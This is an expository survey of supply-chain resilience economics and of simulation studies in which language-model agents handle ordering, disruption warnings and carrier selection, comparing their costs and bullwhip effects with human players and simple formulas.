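A single firm counts only its own profit and takes the reliability of its suppliers as given. If they are very reliable, one working relationship per input is almost certainly enough, so the firm can spend less on its own relationships and rely on what others have spent. Elliott and colleagues proved that, for a range of costs, these choices leave the network right at the threshold. The network can stay there even if every firm knows that a shock may come, because each firm's spending mostly benefits others.

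Procurement agents could either reduce or increase this fragility. If they make it cheaper to find and monitor suppliers, firms in the model would build stronger relationships, perhaps strong enough to leave the fragile range. If their owners score them on price and give them no credit for preventing failures, the agents would probably spend less on relationships than human buyers do. We can't tell from the theory which effect would be larger.

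### Can firms buy too much resilience?

Firms have good reasons of their own to avoid disruptions. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, cite an estimate, based on interviews by the McKinsey Global Institute, that companies can expect to lose an average of 42 percent of one year's pre-tax earnings to disruptions over a decade. A firm with a backup can also win customers from competitors when their supply fails.

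That second reason can make firms diversify too much. Suppose the manufacturer's supplier instead has a 2 percent chance of failing each year. A failure would cost the manufacturer $20 million, so its expected loss is $400,000 a year and it will pay $300,000 for a backup. But if half of the $20 million is profit that competitors would earn by serving its customers, and nobody else is harmed, society's expected loss is only $200,000 a year, which is less than the backup costs.

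Grossman and colleagues weigh this "business stealing" against a benefit that firms ignore, which is that consumers gain more from having a product available than they pay for it. If a 1 percent price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage, the two effects cancel out. But firms still charge more than their costs, and correcting for this makes a subsidy for diversification worthwhile. If customers become more sensitive to price as the price rises, which Grossman and colleagues consider true of many consumer goods, business stealing is the larger effect, and a government might do better to discourage diversification.

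This is a serious objection to counting every dropped backup as a social loss. But each firm in this model needs only one critical input and sells directly to consumers, so one firm's failure never stops another's production. The model therefore leaves out both the harm to business customers that made the backup worth having in the first example and the cascades that Elliott and colleagues study.

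*Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which upstream firms decide how much capacity to build. Even without rare, large shocks, these firms build too little, because market power and missing markets keep them from taking the full social benefit into account. Too much trade also moves to spot markets, where buyers purchase at the current price without a lasting relationship. A spot market can replace a failed supplier only if another firm has spare capacity, so this result need not contradict Elliott and colleagues' finding that perfect spot markets remove the cliff.

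Which result applies to a purchase depends mostly on who bears the loss from a shortage. A shampoo maker whose customers would switch to another brand may well have enough reason, or even too much, to keep a backup. A valve maker whose shortage would stop three factories probably has too little reason to keep one. Agents that buy specialised parts far upstream are closer to the valve example.

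## Simulated supply chains run by ordering agents

In the beer game, people make orders swing even when they have little reason to. Sterman estimated how strongly each of his 44 players reacted to missing stock, and how much of the beer already on order they counted. One factory player ordered about two thirds of the missing stock every week and ignored what was on its way. Beer took three weeks to arrive, so this player had ordered the shortfall about twice over before the first case came. The player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases. On another team, the factory player counted all the beer on order. The distributor on that team placed even larger orders, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

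Sterman also simulated the game with each player replaced by a formula fitted to that player's behaviour. Costs fell by about 5 percent because the formulas applied the players' flawed ordering rules more consistently.

Sterman's players didn't know what customers would buy, so they had some reason to change their forecasts. Croson and Donohue (2006) removed that reason in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*. They told 44 students that customers would want anything from zero to eight cases a week, each number equally likely, and left this on the board for all 48 weeks. The best policy is then to order exactly what the tier below orders, which gives no bullwhip effect. But the students' orders varied more than those of the tier below in 27 of 33 comparisons. The average variance at the factory was about 5.4 times that at the retailer, almost the same as the 5.5 in Sterman's games.

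Under the best policy, a player would order one extra case for each case missing from stock or from the supply line. On average, the students ordered 0.24 extra cases for each case missing from stock and only 0.03 for each case missing from the supply line. All 44 gave the supply line less weight than stock, as did 42 of another 44 students who could see every tier's stock. Five teams of logistics managers behaved much like the students, although many of the managers already knew the game.

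### Agents against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language-model agent. Every week the agent received its stock, its unfilled orders, the latest order from downstream and the two cost figures, and replied with the number of cases to order. Customer demand followed the same pattern as in Sterman's game. Long and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of 12 teams from Georgia Tech, which had more than 100 students in all.

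The student teams spent $3,207 on average over 20 weeks. Older models spent much more, with GPT-4o mini averaging $7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B $11,743. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142, 33 percent less than the students, and Qwen-3 4B averaged $728, 77 percent less. The appendix attributes the $728 result to Qwen2.5 3B, so it is unclear which model produced it. With a spending cap and access to customer demand, the saving reached 80 percent.

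However, the students' average overstates what a typical team spent, because a few games with very high costs raised it, even though Long and colleagues had excluded one team that spent $208,920. The median of the remaining 11 teams was $1,735, and seven teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average. The evidence that Qwen's agents beat people is stronger, since only one team spent less than their average.

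A longer version of the game, with 25 weeks and 30 runs per model, shows how much the agents' costs varied:

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Only the agents' decisions differed between runs of the same model. A company that got an average result in one test of GPT-5 mini could therefore pay more than twice as much the next time, even with the same customers.

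People were even less reliable. Of the seven student teams that played for 25 weeks, three spent more than the worst run of any of these models ($11,841, $14,755 and $79,879). Long and colleagues left the $79,879 result out of their average as an anomaly, which is reasonable for describing ordinary play but makes people look safer than they were. Seven teams are too few to show how often such high costs occur.

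### Agent bullwhip

A formula that receives the same numbers always orders the same amount. A language model produces its answers partly at random, so the same agent in the same position may order 8 cases in one run and 12 in the next. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for the growth of these differences up the chain or over time. To measure growth up the chain, they run the same game many times with identical customer demand, pick one week, and calculate:

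variance across runs of one tier's order ÷ variance across runs of the order from the tier below

A result above 1 means the differences are growing. Suppose that in week 15 of four runs the wholesaler orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the distributor orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.5 and 8, so the ratio is 16. The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares weeks within a single run. A formula that overreacts to every sale has a high bullwhip ratio but no agent bullwhip.

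In 30 runs with Qwen agents, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew as the game went on, because an unusual order in week 5 leaves a tier with unusual stock in week 9, and its agent then has to react to that.

In a real company, demand varies as well, so Long and colleagues split the variance of an order into a demand-driven part and a decision-driven part. Suppose there are two equally likely patterns of demand. Under the first, the factory orders 10 cases in half the runs and 14 in the other half. Under the second, it orders 18 or 26, again equally often. The average orders are 12 and 22, and the variance of those averages, 25, is the demand-driven part. The variances within the patterns are 4 and 16, and their average, 10, is the decision-driven part. The two parts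 add up to 35, the variance of all four orders taken together.

When demand is constant, any variation in orders must come from the agents' decisions. Long and colleagues simulated the chain with customers who bought exactly four cases every week, so every tier could have ordered four each time. The factory's orders still differed widely between runs.

Their mathematical model shows how small errors can grow this much. Each tier follows an order-up-to policy but adds a random error to its target. If the error raises the target by one case, the tier orders one case too many this week and one too few next week, when the target returns to normal. The tier above treats both orders as real demand. Suppose the target covers three weeks of forecast demand and the forecast gives the newest order a weight of 0.2. Each tier then multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least 2.6. If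 a typical error at every tier is about one case (a variance of 1), the factory's orders typically deviate by about seven and a half cases (a variance of at least 56), even though customers never change what they buy. The model allows negative orders, and Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow its formula.

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between runs by asking the model for each order 10 and then 100 times and using the most common answer, but the runs still differed about as much. They blame poor ordering policies, since a model that over-reacts to unfilled orders or fails to account for orders already on their way will usually do so in most of its 100 answers. Poor policies can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that was wrong in exactly the same way every time would produce identical runs. The most common answer must sometimes have differed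 between runs, probably when two order sizes were almost equally common, and the supply chain then enlarged the difference.

### A chain with a fire at the top

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small models from 2026 in a chain adapted from a classroom game. A supplier makes the goods and sells them to a factory, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a retailer. Each company tries to increase its own cash and stock. Customers want about 12 units per period, an order normally takes three periods to arrive, and a company loses any sale it can't fill. In half the games, a fire in period 5 destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods.

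Amar also ran the chain with two simple rules. One orders exactly what the customer below has just ordered, and the other is an order-up-to policy with a smoothed forecast. The table gives bullwhip ratios relative to final customer demand, averaged over three sequences of demand:

| Who orders | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
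| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 |

The agents' ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. The order-up-to rule also had high ratios, and at the supplier they were higher than GPT-6 Luna's both with and without the fire. In five of the six combinations of model and condition, the whole chain ended with less cash and stock under the agents than under the rules.

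Much of the amplification came from batching, in which the agents let their stock run down and then bought a lot at once. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions, compared with 17 percent for the order-up-to rule. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. In Lee and colleagues' theory, buyers batch orders to save on a fixed cost per order, but the simulation had no such cost. Making orders almost free to place should reduce batching by a rational buyer, but it may do little to reduce batching by a language model.

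Even with the fire, customers received almost everything they wanted. But each company started with 24 units, so the three that the fire didn't hit had 72 between them, enough for six periods of sales, and production stopped for only three periods. A chain with less stock might well have run out. The game therefore shows that agents can amplify the effect of a fire on orders, but it hardly tests whether they would turn a fire into a shortage.

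The results also changed when Amar repeated the games with the same demand and the same instructions. In one game with the fire, Luna's ratio at the supplier was 8 the first time and 134 the second. The fire seemed to multiply Luna's ratio at the factory by six in the second set of runs, but had made almost no difference in the first. Amar concludes that three demand sequences are far too few to show how a particular model responds to a disruption. Both models that she reran still amplified orders more than the copying rule at every tier, and DeepSeek still amplified them more than the order-up-to rule.

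Some apparent decisions were technical failures. In the first set, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 replies hit a length limit before the model had given an order, and the program recorded each as an order of zero. Seven still failed after Amar tripled the limit. A real purchasing system could have the same problem if it treated a missing reply as a decision to buy nothing.

### Four copies of the same model

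Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran more repetitions, with 32 games for each set-up. They used the same demand as Croson and Donohue and filled all four roles with the same model, either DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Every team showed a clear bullwhip effect, with reported increases in order variance of 74 to 82 percent. The agents also gave the supply line less weight than stock, as the students had.

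The typical agent ordered somewhat more steadily than the typical person, though. The median variance of an agent's orders was between 12 and 23, depending on the model. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) describes two repeats of the human experiment, in Texas and Wisconsin, where the medians were 20 and 31. The average variances were much further apart, at 29 to 58 for the agents and 8,434 and 1,148 for the people, but a few extreme players account for most of that gap.

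Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave older models the tasks from nine operations management experiments. The models usually reproduced the main effect but often missed the spread of human answers, so they are a poor substitute for real people in judging how badly a human team can go wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also put one stronger model into a team of weaker ones. Each agent was instructed to minimise its own costs, and a stronger wholesaler, distributor or factory did so but raised the total cost of the chain. This is a small experimental example of local savings increasing system cost. Four stronger agents together had a lower total cost than four weaker ones (487 compared with 751 for the DeepSeek models, and 567 compared with 642 for the GPT models). A company that installs a better agent than its neighbours in the chain could therefore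 raise the total cost for a while, even if the cost would fall once every company used that agent.

### Better than people, worse than a formula

Human teams are an easy benchmark, since Sterman's teams spent ten times as much as they would have by following a simple formula. If the Georgia Tech students did about as badly, agents that spent 77 percent less than the students would still have spent more than twice as much as they would have by following the formula.

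This calculation is rough. The games and players differed, and Long and colleagues ran no formula for comparison. Sterman also found the best settings for his formula by simulating the same game he used to test it, which a company can't do with next year's demand. However, training Qwen's agents on simulated games cut their average cost over 25 weeks from $1,585 to $952, so the untrained agents were far from the best possible policy.

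Amar's comparison is more direct, and the simple rules mostly performed better. Jiang and colleagues also tested a formula that follows recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They count this against the formula because they wanted a stand-in for human players, but it is an advantage for a company that needs steady orders. The result is a little surprising because, under Chen and colleagues' theory, a rule that keeps updating its forecast should amplify swings in orders. The formula's maximum order size may have helped, and the test counted only how often variance rose from one tier to the next. Jiang and colleagues don't report costs for the formula.

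The evidence suggests that a good agent would probably lower costs for a company whose managers still order by hand, and might also avoid some disasters. A company that already uses a well-chosen formula would probably get more erratic orders if it switched to an untrained language model. Many large companies are closer to the second case, at least for routine goods.

Better models may narrow the gap. Costs fell sharply between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and all the models in these studies were either small or older than the best now available. But even with GPT-6 Luna, a recent model, results differed 17-fold between identical games. Instructions also affect how much stock agents hold. In *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, agents with a risk-averse profile held the most.

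Like the classroom beer game, all these chains have one product and one company at each tier, so agents cannot choose suppliers or compete for scarce goods. The only external disruption is Amar's fire, although Joo and colleagues have tested ordering agents with typhoon warnings.

Simulations with only one buyer per tier probably exaggerate the harm from random errors. Suppose a wholesaler serves 100 retailers that each need 8 cases a week, and each retailer's agent typically orders 5 too many or 5 too few. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the wholesaler's total of 800 typically varies by about 50 cases, or 6 percent. If all 100 agents make the same error in the same week, the total is off by 500 cases, or 63 percent. Copies of one model that all leave out orders that haven't arrived yet after the same jump in sales would be much closer to the second case. A simulation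 with a single retailer can't show the difference between independent and shared errors.

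## Ordering agents facing warnings and disruptions

A storm warning can lead many agents to make the same error at once, because every company reads it on the same day. Joo and colleagues tested how ordering agents respond to such a warning in their four-tier chain, with a port between the overseas factory and the importer. When the port closes, the importer receives nothing, but the wholesaler and retailer can keep buying as long as the companies above them have stock.

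### A warning that may be wrong

On day 11, all four agents read that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port for about three days. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30, and on day 16 the port authority announces whether the port will close. If it closes, no cargo passes on days 17 to 19. Afterwards the port releases at most five units a day, compared with four in normal times, so the backlog lasts until about day 31. Joo and colleagues based the storm on records of ship arrivals at 136 ports during 240 typhoons. A three-day closure is severe by that record, in which the median disruption led to the loss of 1.8 days' worth of normal traffic.

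Goods take four days to reach the importer, so only its orders from days 11 and 12 can arrive before the closure. The importer cannot cancel them if the storm turns away.

For comparison, Joo and colleagues gave the order-up-to rule a simple response to warnings. A three-day closure costs the importer 12 units of supply, so a 50 percent chance of closure means an expected loss of 6 units. The rule raises the importer's stock target by a multiple of that loss, and the best multiple was one half, or 3 extra units. This lowered expected cost (the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) by 6.3 across 1,000 sequences of customer demand, and by 7.8 on the ten sequences that the agents also faced. Adding the full 6 units did not lower expected cost over the 1,000 sequences. Even a good response to this warning therefore saves only about 1 percent of the chain's cost.

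The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all set to low reasoning effort. In each chain, one model filled all four roles.

| Who orders | Extra units ordered on days 11 to 15, if the storm heads for the port | Change in expected cost caused by the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule, best buffer | 7.0 | −7.8 |
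| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The warning raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand sequences. If the warning had no effect, a model's costs would change in the same direction on all ten only about once in 500 experiments. Terra's cost rose on five sequences and Sol's on seven, so neither model's average change differs significantly from zero. However, Sol did significantly worse than the best rule.

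Most of Terra's and Sol's losses came from false alarms, when they paid to hold stock that nobody needed. Opus and Sonnet lost even more when the warning came true. This is harder to explain, because extra stock should help in that case.

### Stock in the wrong place

Suppose the retailer, wholesaler and importer each order 6 extra units on day 11. The importer's 6 arrive on day 15, in time. But the wholesaler's extra order reaches the importer on day 13, and the retailer's, passed on by the wholesaler, reaches it on day 15. These two orders empty the stock of the importer, the only one of the three companies that the port supplies directly, because it has to send out 12 extra units with only 6 extra coming in. It can reorder on day 13, but those goods would arrive on day 17, when the port is shut.

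The order-up-to rule has the same problem if every tier adds a buffer. In the sequences where the storm heads for the port and closes it, a full buffer at every tier cut the retailer's backlog from 65.7 to 38.0 unit-days (one unit-day is one unit owed for one day), but raised the importer's from 107.9 to 146.6. The chain's cost rose by 77.6. Companies compete for stock, as in ration gaming, but here a forecast alone can start the competition.

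Every agent's instructions included the port's location, but the Sol, Opus and Sonnet retailers and wholesalers all still stocked up. One Sonnet retailer gave a possible closure as a reason for "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4".

Sonnet ordered fewer extra units than Opus but lost nearly three times as much. Order-up-to buffers that produced as many extra orders lost only 23 to 37, so the size of Sonnet's reaction can't be the main reason. Sonnet timed its orders worse than the other models did. It placed 27 percent of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, compared with 38 to 51 percent for the others. From day 16 to day 19 it ordered about 31 more units than in the same closure without a warning, while the others ordered fewer. When the closure came, its importer's backlog tripled.

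Sonnet's agents also took the least account of goods already on order. They gave these goods at most 27 percent of the weight they gave to stock, compared with 34 percent for Sterman's players and 47 to 90 percent for the other three models. With four models, this pattern is only suggestive.

I would not read all of this cost as harm to customers, though.

The measure counts a unit that the importer owes the wholesaler the same as one that the retailer owes a shopper. Almost all of Sonnet's additional backlog was at the importer, so shoppers hardly waited longer. When the order-up-to rule added buffers at every tier, shoppers waited less.

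Whether a warning is worthwhile also depends on the penalty for shortages. In the closures that followed an upward update, the warning raised Sol's holding costs by 54.8 and lowered its backlog costs by 49.2. If each backlogged unit had cost twice as much, the same orders would have made the warning worthwhile in those closures, though not necessarily after counting false alarms.

In normal weather, all four models ordered steadily, with average bullwhip ratios below 1 at every tier. They did far better than the agents in Amar's chain, perhaps because they knew the range of customer demand. A company could therefore test such agents in calm conditions, find no order swings, and learn little about how they respond to a warning.

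### Lean chains lose more when the port closes

The same experiment shows what the extra stock was worth. Without any warning, the costs on the ten demand sequences were:

| Who orders | Port stays open | Added by a closure | Total with a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | 55 | 649 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 47 | 666 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 37 | 723 |
| Opus 5.5 | 852 | 15 | 867 |
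| Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 14 | 1,065 |

The closure raised the cost of the lean order-up-to chain by 9 percent and that of the Sonnet chain by about 1 percent. By the definition of fragility used here, the chain with the best-chosen stock targets was the most fragile of the five, and the wasteful chains were sturdier only because they happened to hold excess stock. That stock was still not worth its cost. Opus cost 259 more than the rule in normal conditions and saved 40 when the port closed, so the closure would have to be more than six times as damaging for the savings to cover the cost of the extra stock.

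A rule fitted to Sterman's human players also had a high cost in normal conditions, at 1,284, more than any of the agents. But over the 1,000 demand sequences, a closure added only 34 to its cost, compared with 116 for the order-up-to rule. Replacing such buyers with a good formula or a good agent would save a lot of money but also remove an unplanned buffer. Among the four models, the cheaper a chain was in normal conditions, the more the closure added to its cost. If that pattern holds, agents that get better at minimising everyday cost will become more exposed to closures, unless someone gives them a reason to hold stock for rare events.

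### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Joo and colleagues told their agents the probability of a closure, but companies more often have to infer trouble from late ships and partly filled orders. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests this with an agent that runs purchasing for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. The agent can't directly see demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality or the state of the Suez Canal. Each week it sees imperfect signs of these conditions, such as ship counts and waiting times. It chooses how much to order, from whom and by which route, and writes down its reasons. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks or more, air freight costs $15 and takes one week, and a lost sale costs $20.

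A high cost in such a test could mean that the agent missed the problem or that it responded badly. Comparing the agent with a policy that has access to the hidden conditions doesn't show which, so Deb and Krishnan built a reference policy that has only the agent's information. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the signs into probabilities. For example, canal traffic collapses in the same way in a false alarm and in the first week of a real closure. If the canal is already on alert, a closure has a 50 percent chance of following and a false alarm 20 percent. After traffic collapses, the chance of a real closure is therefore 50/70, or about 71 percent. The policy tracks these probabilities for all six conditions, simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

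The agent's score is

(cost of a simple rule − cost of the agent) ÷ (cost of the simple rule − cost of the reference policy)

The simple rule is an order-up-to policy that ignores every sign of trouble. An agent scores 0 if it does as well as that rule and 1 if it matches the reference policy. In one scenario the rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a score of 0.26. Each model played 50 scenarios:

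| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average score | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

Another language model read the four models' written reasons and judged that all four had noticed most problems, typically within a week. Yet two of the four did worse on average than a rule that cannot detect problems. DeepSeek beat the rule in more than half of the scenarios and had a median score of 0.15, but a minority of very expensive runs pulled its average below zero. Those runs matter more than the median in a study of fragility.

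Sonnet 5 once responded too little. It recognised that the port was congested, and by week 22 it had no stock left. It still ordered nothing because it was relying on 104 units already on their way, but the congestion it had identified was holding these up and they could not arrive in time. Lost sales and other costs came to between $660 and $823 in each of four weeks. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared. Sterman's players made the opposite mistake and forgot goods that were already on their way.

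DeepSeek made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. It had diagnosed the closure correctly, but it kept paying for its response after the canal reopened.

A language model can also judge delayed goods better than a formula because it is free to reinterpret the numbers, but that freedom can lead to false alarms. In one case in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a formula counted 936 units as on their way and recommended ordering nothing. The model sensibly reduced the usable total to 390 and ordered 210. In another case, a Gemini model mistook a jump in demand from about 100 to 145 for a lasting change, then lowered its estimate to 113 a few periods later.

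Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents' main weakness is in responding to disruptions rather than noticing them. This is mostly convincing, but their reference policy has the advantage, which they disclose, of knowing the true probabilities behind the scenarios. Port congestion, for instance, usually has an 85 percent chance of lasting another week. An agent can identify the congestion correctly without knowing that, so part of the gap between the agents and the reference policy may come from poor forecasts. Not knowing the probabilities doesn't explain why DeepSeek and Grok did worse than the simple rule, since they could have followed a similar rule themselves.

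In their scenarios with long-lasting disruptions, 34 to 43 percent of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem still ended in a stockout. These figures need more careful interpretation because severe problems are easier to notice, and a stockout may result from an order placed weeks earlier.

### Early alerts about drug shortages

An early warning of a drug shortage may persuade manufacturers to expand, but it may also lead hospitals to hoard. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang et al., 2026) simulated such warnings with language-model agents acting as the manufacturers, a single buyer for all hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patient demand was constant. In the runs that compared alert policies, each manufacturer had a 5 percent chance per quarter of temporarily losing a fifth of its capacity. The others could expand, but new capacity took a quarter to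 become available.

When the FDA agent issued alerts at early signs of trouble instead of waiting for a confirmed shortage, the buyer's average stockpiling rose from 7.7 to 16.9 percent. Total supply hardly changed, because the manufacturers doubted that demand would last and held back. The buyer had less to lose by ordering extra, since a missing unit cost it 11 times as much as a unit in storage.

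Suppose patients need 100 doses and four manufacturers can make 25 each. If one manufacturer loses a fifth of its capacity, supply falls to 95. A buyer that orders 100 doses is 5 short, and one that orders 117 appears to be 22 short, although patients still need only 100. The extra orders take nothing from anyone else if one buyer orders for the whole country, but if many hospitals order separately, the quickest could leave the others with less.

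The size of the effect is doubtful for two reasons. First, the buyer's instructions named FDA alerts as a reason to stockpile, so more alerts probably led to more stockpiling. Second, Cui and colleagues ran this comparison on 40 past shortages with no recorded cause, and their simulation matched those shortages poorly. With GPT-4o, the simulated shortages ended about 35 percent sooner than the real ones. They conclude that early alerts made shortages harder to resolve, but they don't report resolution times for that comparison.

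Withholding alerts was no better. In simulations of 11 shortages that began when a manufacturer stopped production, the shortages lasted 4.5 percent longer than the real ones when the simulation included alerts and 19.1 percent longer when it did not. *What If Early Warnings Make Lifesaving Drug Supplies Scarce?* (2026), a research summary from the Indian School of Business, describes a separate study with a similarly mixed result. Disclosing disruptions can lead manufacturers to invest in capacity, but they often wait for the market to react before producing more, which can make shortages shorter but more frequent.

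### Too much, too little or too late

These agents erred in different ways, so a company could not correct them all by telling them to be calmer or more cautious. More caution would have helped Sonnet 5 when it ran out of stock while a port was blocked, but it would have made Opus 5.5's response to the typhoon warning even more expensive. Sonnet 5.5 ordered too much in total but too little in the two days when orders could still arrive.

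Agents may loosely tend to over-react to forecasts and under-react once trouble drags on. They over-reacted to the typhoon warning and the early drug alerts, and they ran out of stock during long port congestion. But in *CyPortQA*, Kuai, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models to interpret real cyclone forecasts for US ports, and the models often chose too low an alert level, according to Joo and colleagues. Joo and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference, because an agent that orders daily can build up an excess by adding a little each day, while a model choosing an alert level answers only once.

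The typhoon results come from a single storm with fixed dates. Joo and colleagues also tested the order-up-to rule with other storms, shorter closures and higher shortage penalties, and a small buffer at the importer always worked best. They did not test the agents under those conditions. A three-week closure might make the lean chain far more expensive than the overstocked ones, and severe supply chain failures usually happen in long disruptions like that, not in three-day interruptions.

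STOCKTAKE has more variety, but Deb and Krishnan deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so the scores don't predict costs in an ordinary year. Each model also played each scenario only once. Amar's results changed so much between identical games that the averages over STOCKTAKE's 50 scenarios are more reliable than any single run, including the two striking failures.

None of the three simulations included people, so they can't show whether human buyers would have handled the same warnings better. The simulations also didn't have companies in the same tier compete with each other. If a hundred importers all read the typhoon warning on day 11, they would order from the same factories and later wait in the same queue at the port, where each importer's extra orders would delay everyone else's.

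## Simulated markets in which agents choose suppliers

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a market in which fifty competing shippers (companies with freight to send) buy transport from twenty carriers (trucking companies). A language model chooses each shipper's carrier.

Every day for 30 days, each shipper has one load to send. Its agent reads a list showing each carrier's price, customer rating, daily capacity and specialty score, and ranks three carriers. The platform offers the load to those three in order until it finds one that isn't full. If all three are full, nobody carries the load and the shipper bears a delay cost. The shippers have five different priorities, such as low cost or reliability.

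An average load weighs 16 tons, so the shippers send about 800 tons a day. The carriers can move about 1,040 tons between them, but the average carrier has room for only about three loads. Overnight, each carrier changes its price:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (tons requested ÷ capacity − 1)]

The tons requested include loads that the carrier rejected. A carrier with room for 50 tons that receives requests for 150 therefore raises its price by 20 percent, up to a fixed ceiling.

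### One favourite on the first day

In five runs with GPT-5.4 mini, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents made the same carrier their first choice on day one. In a later comparison, as many as 38 agents (76 percent) did so. The three most popular carriers received 79 percent of first choices on average, compared with the 15 percent they would have received under an even spread.

The agents couldn't see each other's choices, but they read similar lists and found the same bargain. In one set of carriers, the favourite was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also chose it more often than any other. Ezaki and colleagues drew new carriers for each run, and each run had a different favourite.

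Monoculture theory predicts this crowding, though the simulation probably exaggerates it. All fifty agents had the same instructions apart from their priority, and none had a contract or a history with a carrier. Ezaki and colleagues therefore treat the day-one result as an upper bound.

### What spread the demand out

By the last five days, the top three carriers' share of first choices had settled at an average of 42 percent across five runs, compared with 18 percent when shippers chose at random. Across ten runs the average was 46 percent, and in the most concentrated run the top three kept more than 60 percent.

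The favourite could accept only a few loads, so most of the agents that wanted it got their second or third choice, or nothing. It also became expensive. In one run its price reached the ceiling by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent.

The overflow gave work to carriers with few or no reviews. One of them was among the most reliable in the market, with a true score of 0.90, but started with a rating of 0.25 from four early reviews. It carried 81 loads in the month and finished with a rating of 0.84. In the theory of repeated auctions, suppliers without orders eventually leave, but here the favourite had too little capacity to carry every load, so its competitors still got work.

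Ezaki and colleagues conclude that rejected loads spread demand across carriers and that rising prices affected only how fast it spread. When they slowed price changes to a half and then a fifth of the normal rate, the favourite carrier lost its lead more slowly but ended with about the same share. I don't think this separates the two causes, because prices moved quickly even at the slowest setting. If 37 average loads go to a carrier with room for 52 tons, its price still rises by about 21 percent overnight. No run kept prices fixed, so it is unclear how far rejections alone would have spread demand.

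The correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per ton and unit of distance, and halved their surplus. Surplus is the value of a delivered load (1.2) minus its price, and each undelivered load counts as −0.3. An agent that picks the cheapest good carrier saves its own shipper money now but raises the price other shippers face later, a small example of local and system costs diverging.

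### Three models and one fixed rule

The models favoured the same carrier on day one but differed in how long the crowding lasted. With all twenty carriers listed, the top three's final share was 51 percent with Gemini and 43 percent with GPT. With Claude it stayed between 25 and 31 percent however many carriers were listed. Ezaki and colleagues don't explain why Claude's choices spread out more.

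List length mattered for the other two models. With GPT, the share was at most 31 percent when agents saw ten carriers or fewer, and 40 percent when they saw fifteen. Part of the reason is that if each agent sees a random five of the twenty carriers, any one carrier appears on only a quarter of the lists, so the agents can't all choose it.

To measure the effect of overlapping lists, Ezaki and colleagues replayed the day-one choices with lists of different lengths and kept prices and capacity fixed. The top three carriers' share rose from 44 percent with three carriers per list to 73 percent with ten, but only to 78 percent with fifteen. In the full market, the share jumped between ten and fifteen, so overlapping lists can't be the whole explanation.

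The worst result came from a conventional program that scored every carrier using fixed weights on price, rating, capacity and specialty. All fifty shippers used the same weights. With all twenty carriers listed, only 23 percent of loads moved, compared with about 90 percent under the language models. If every shipper ranks the same three carriers, those three can move at most about 210 of the 800 tons.

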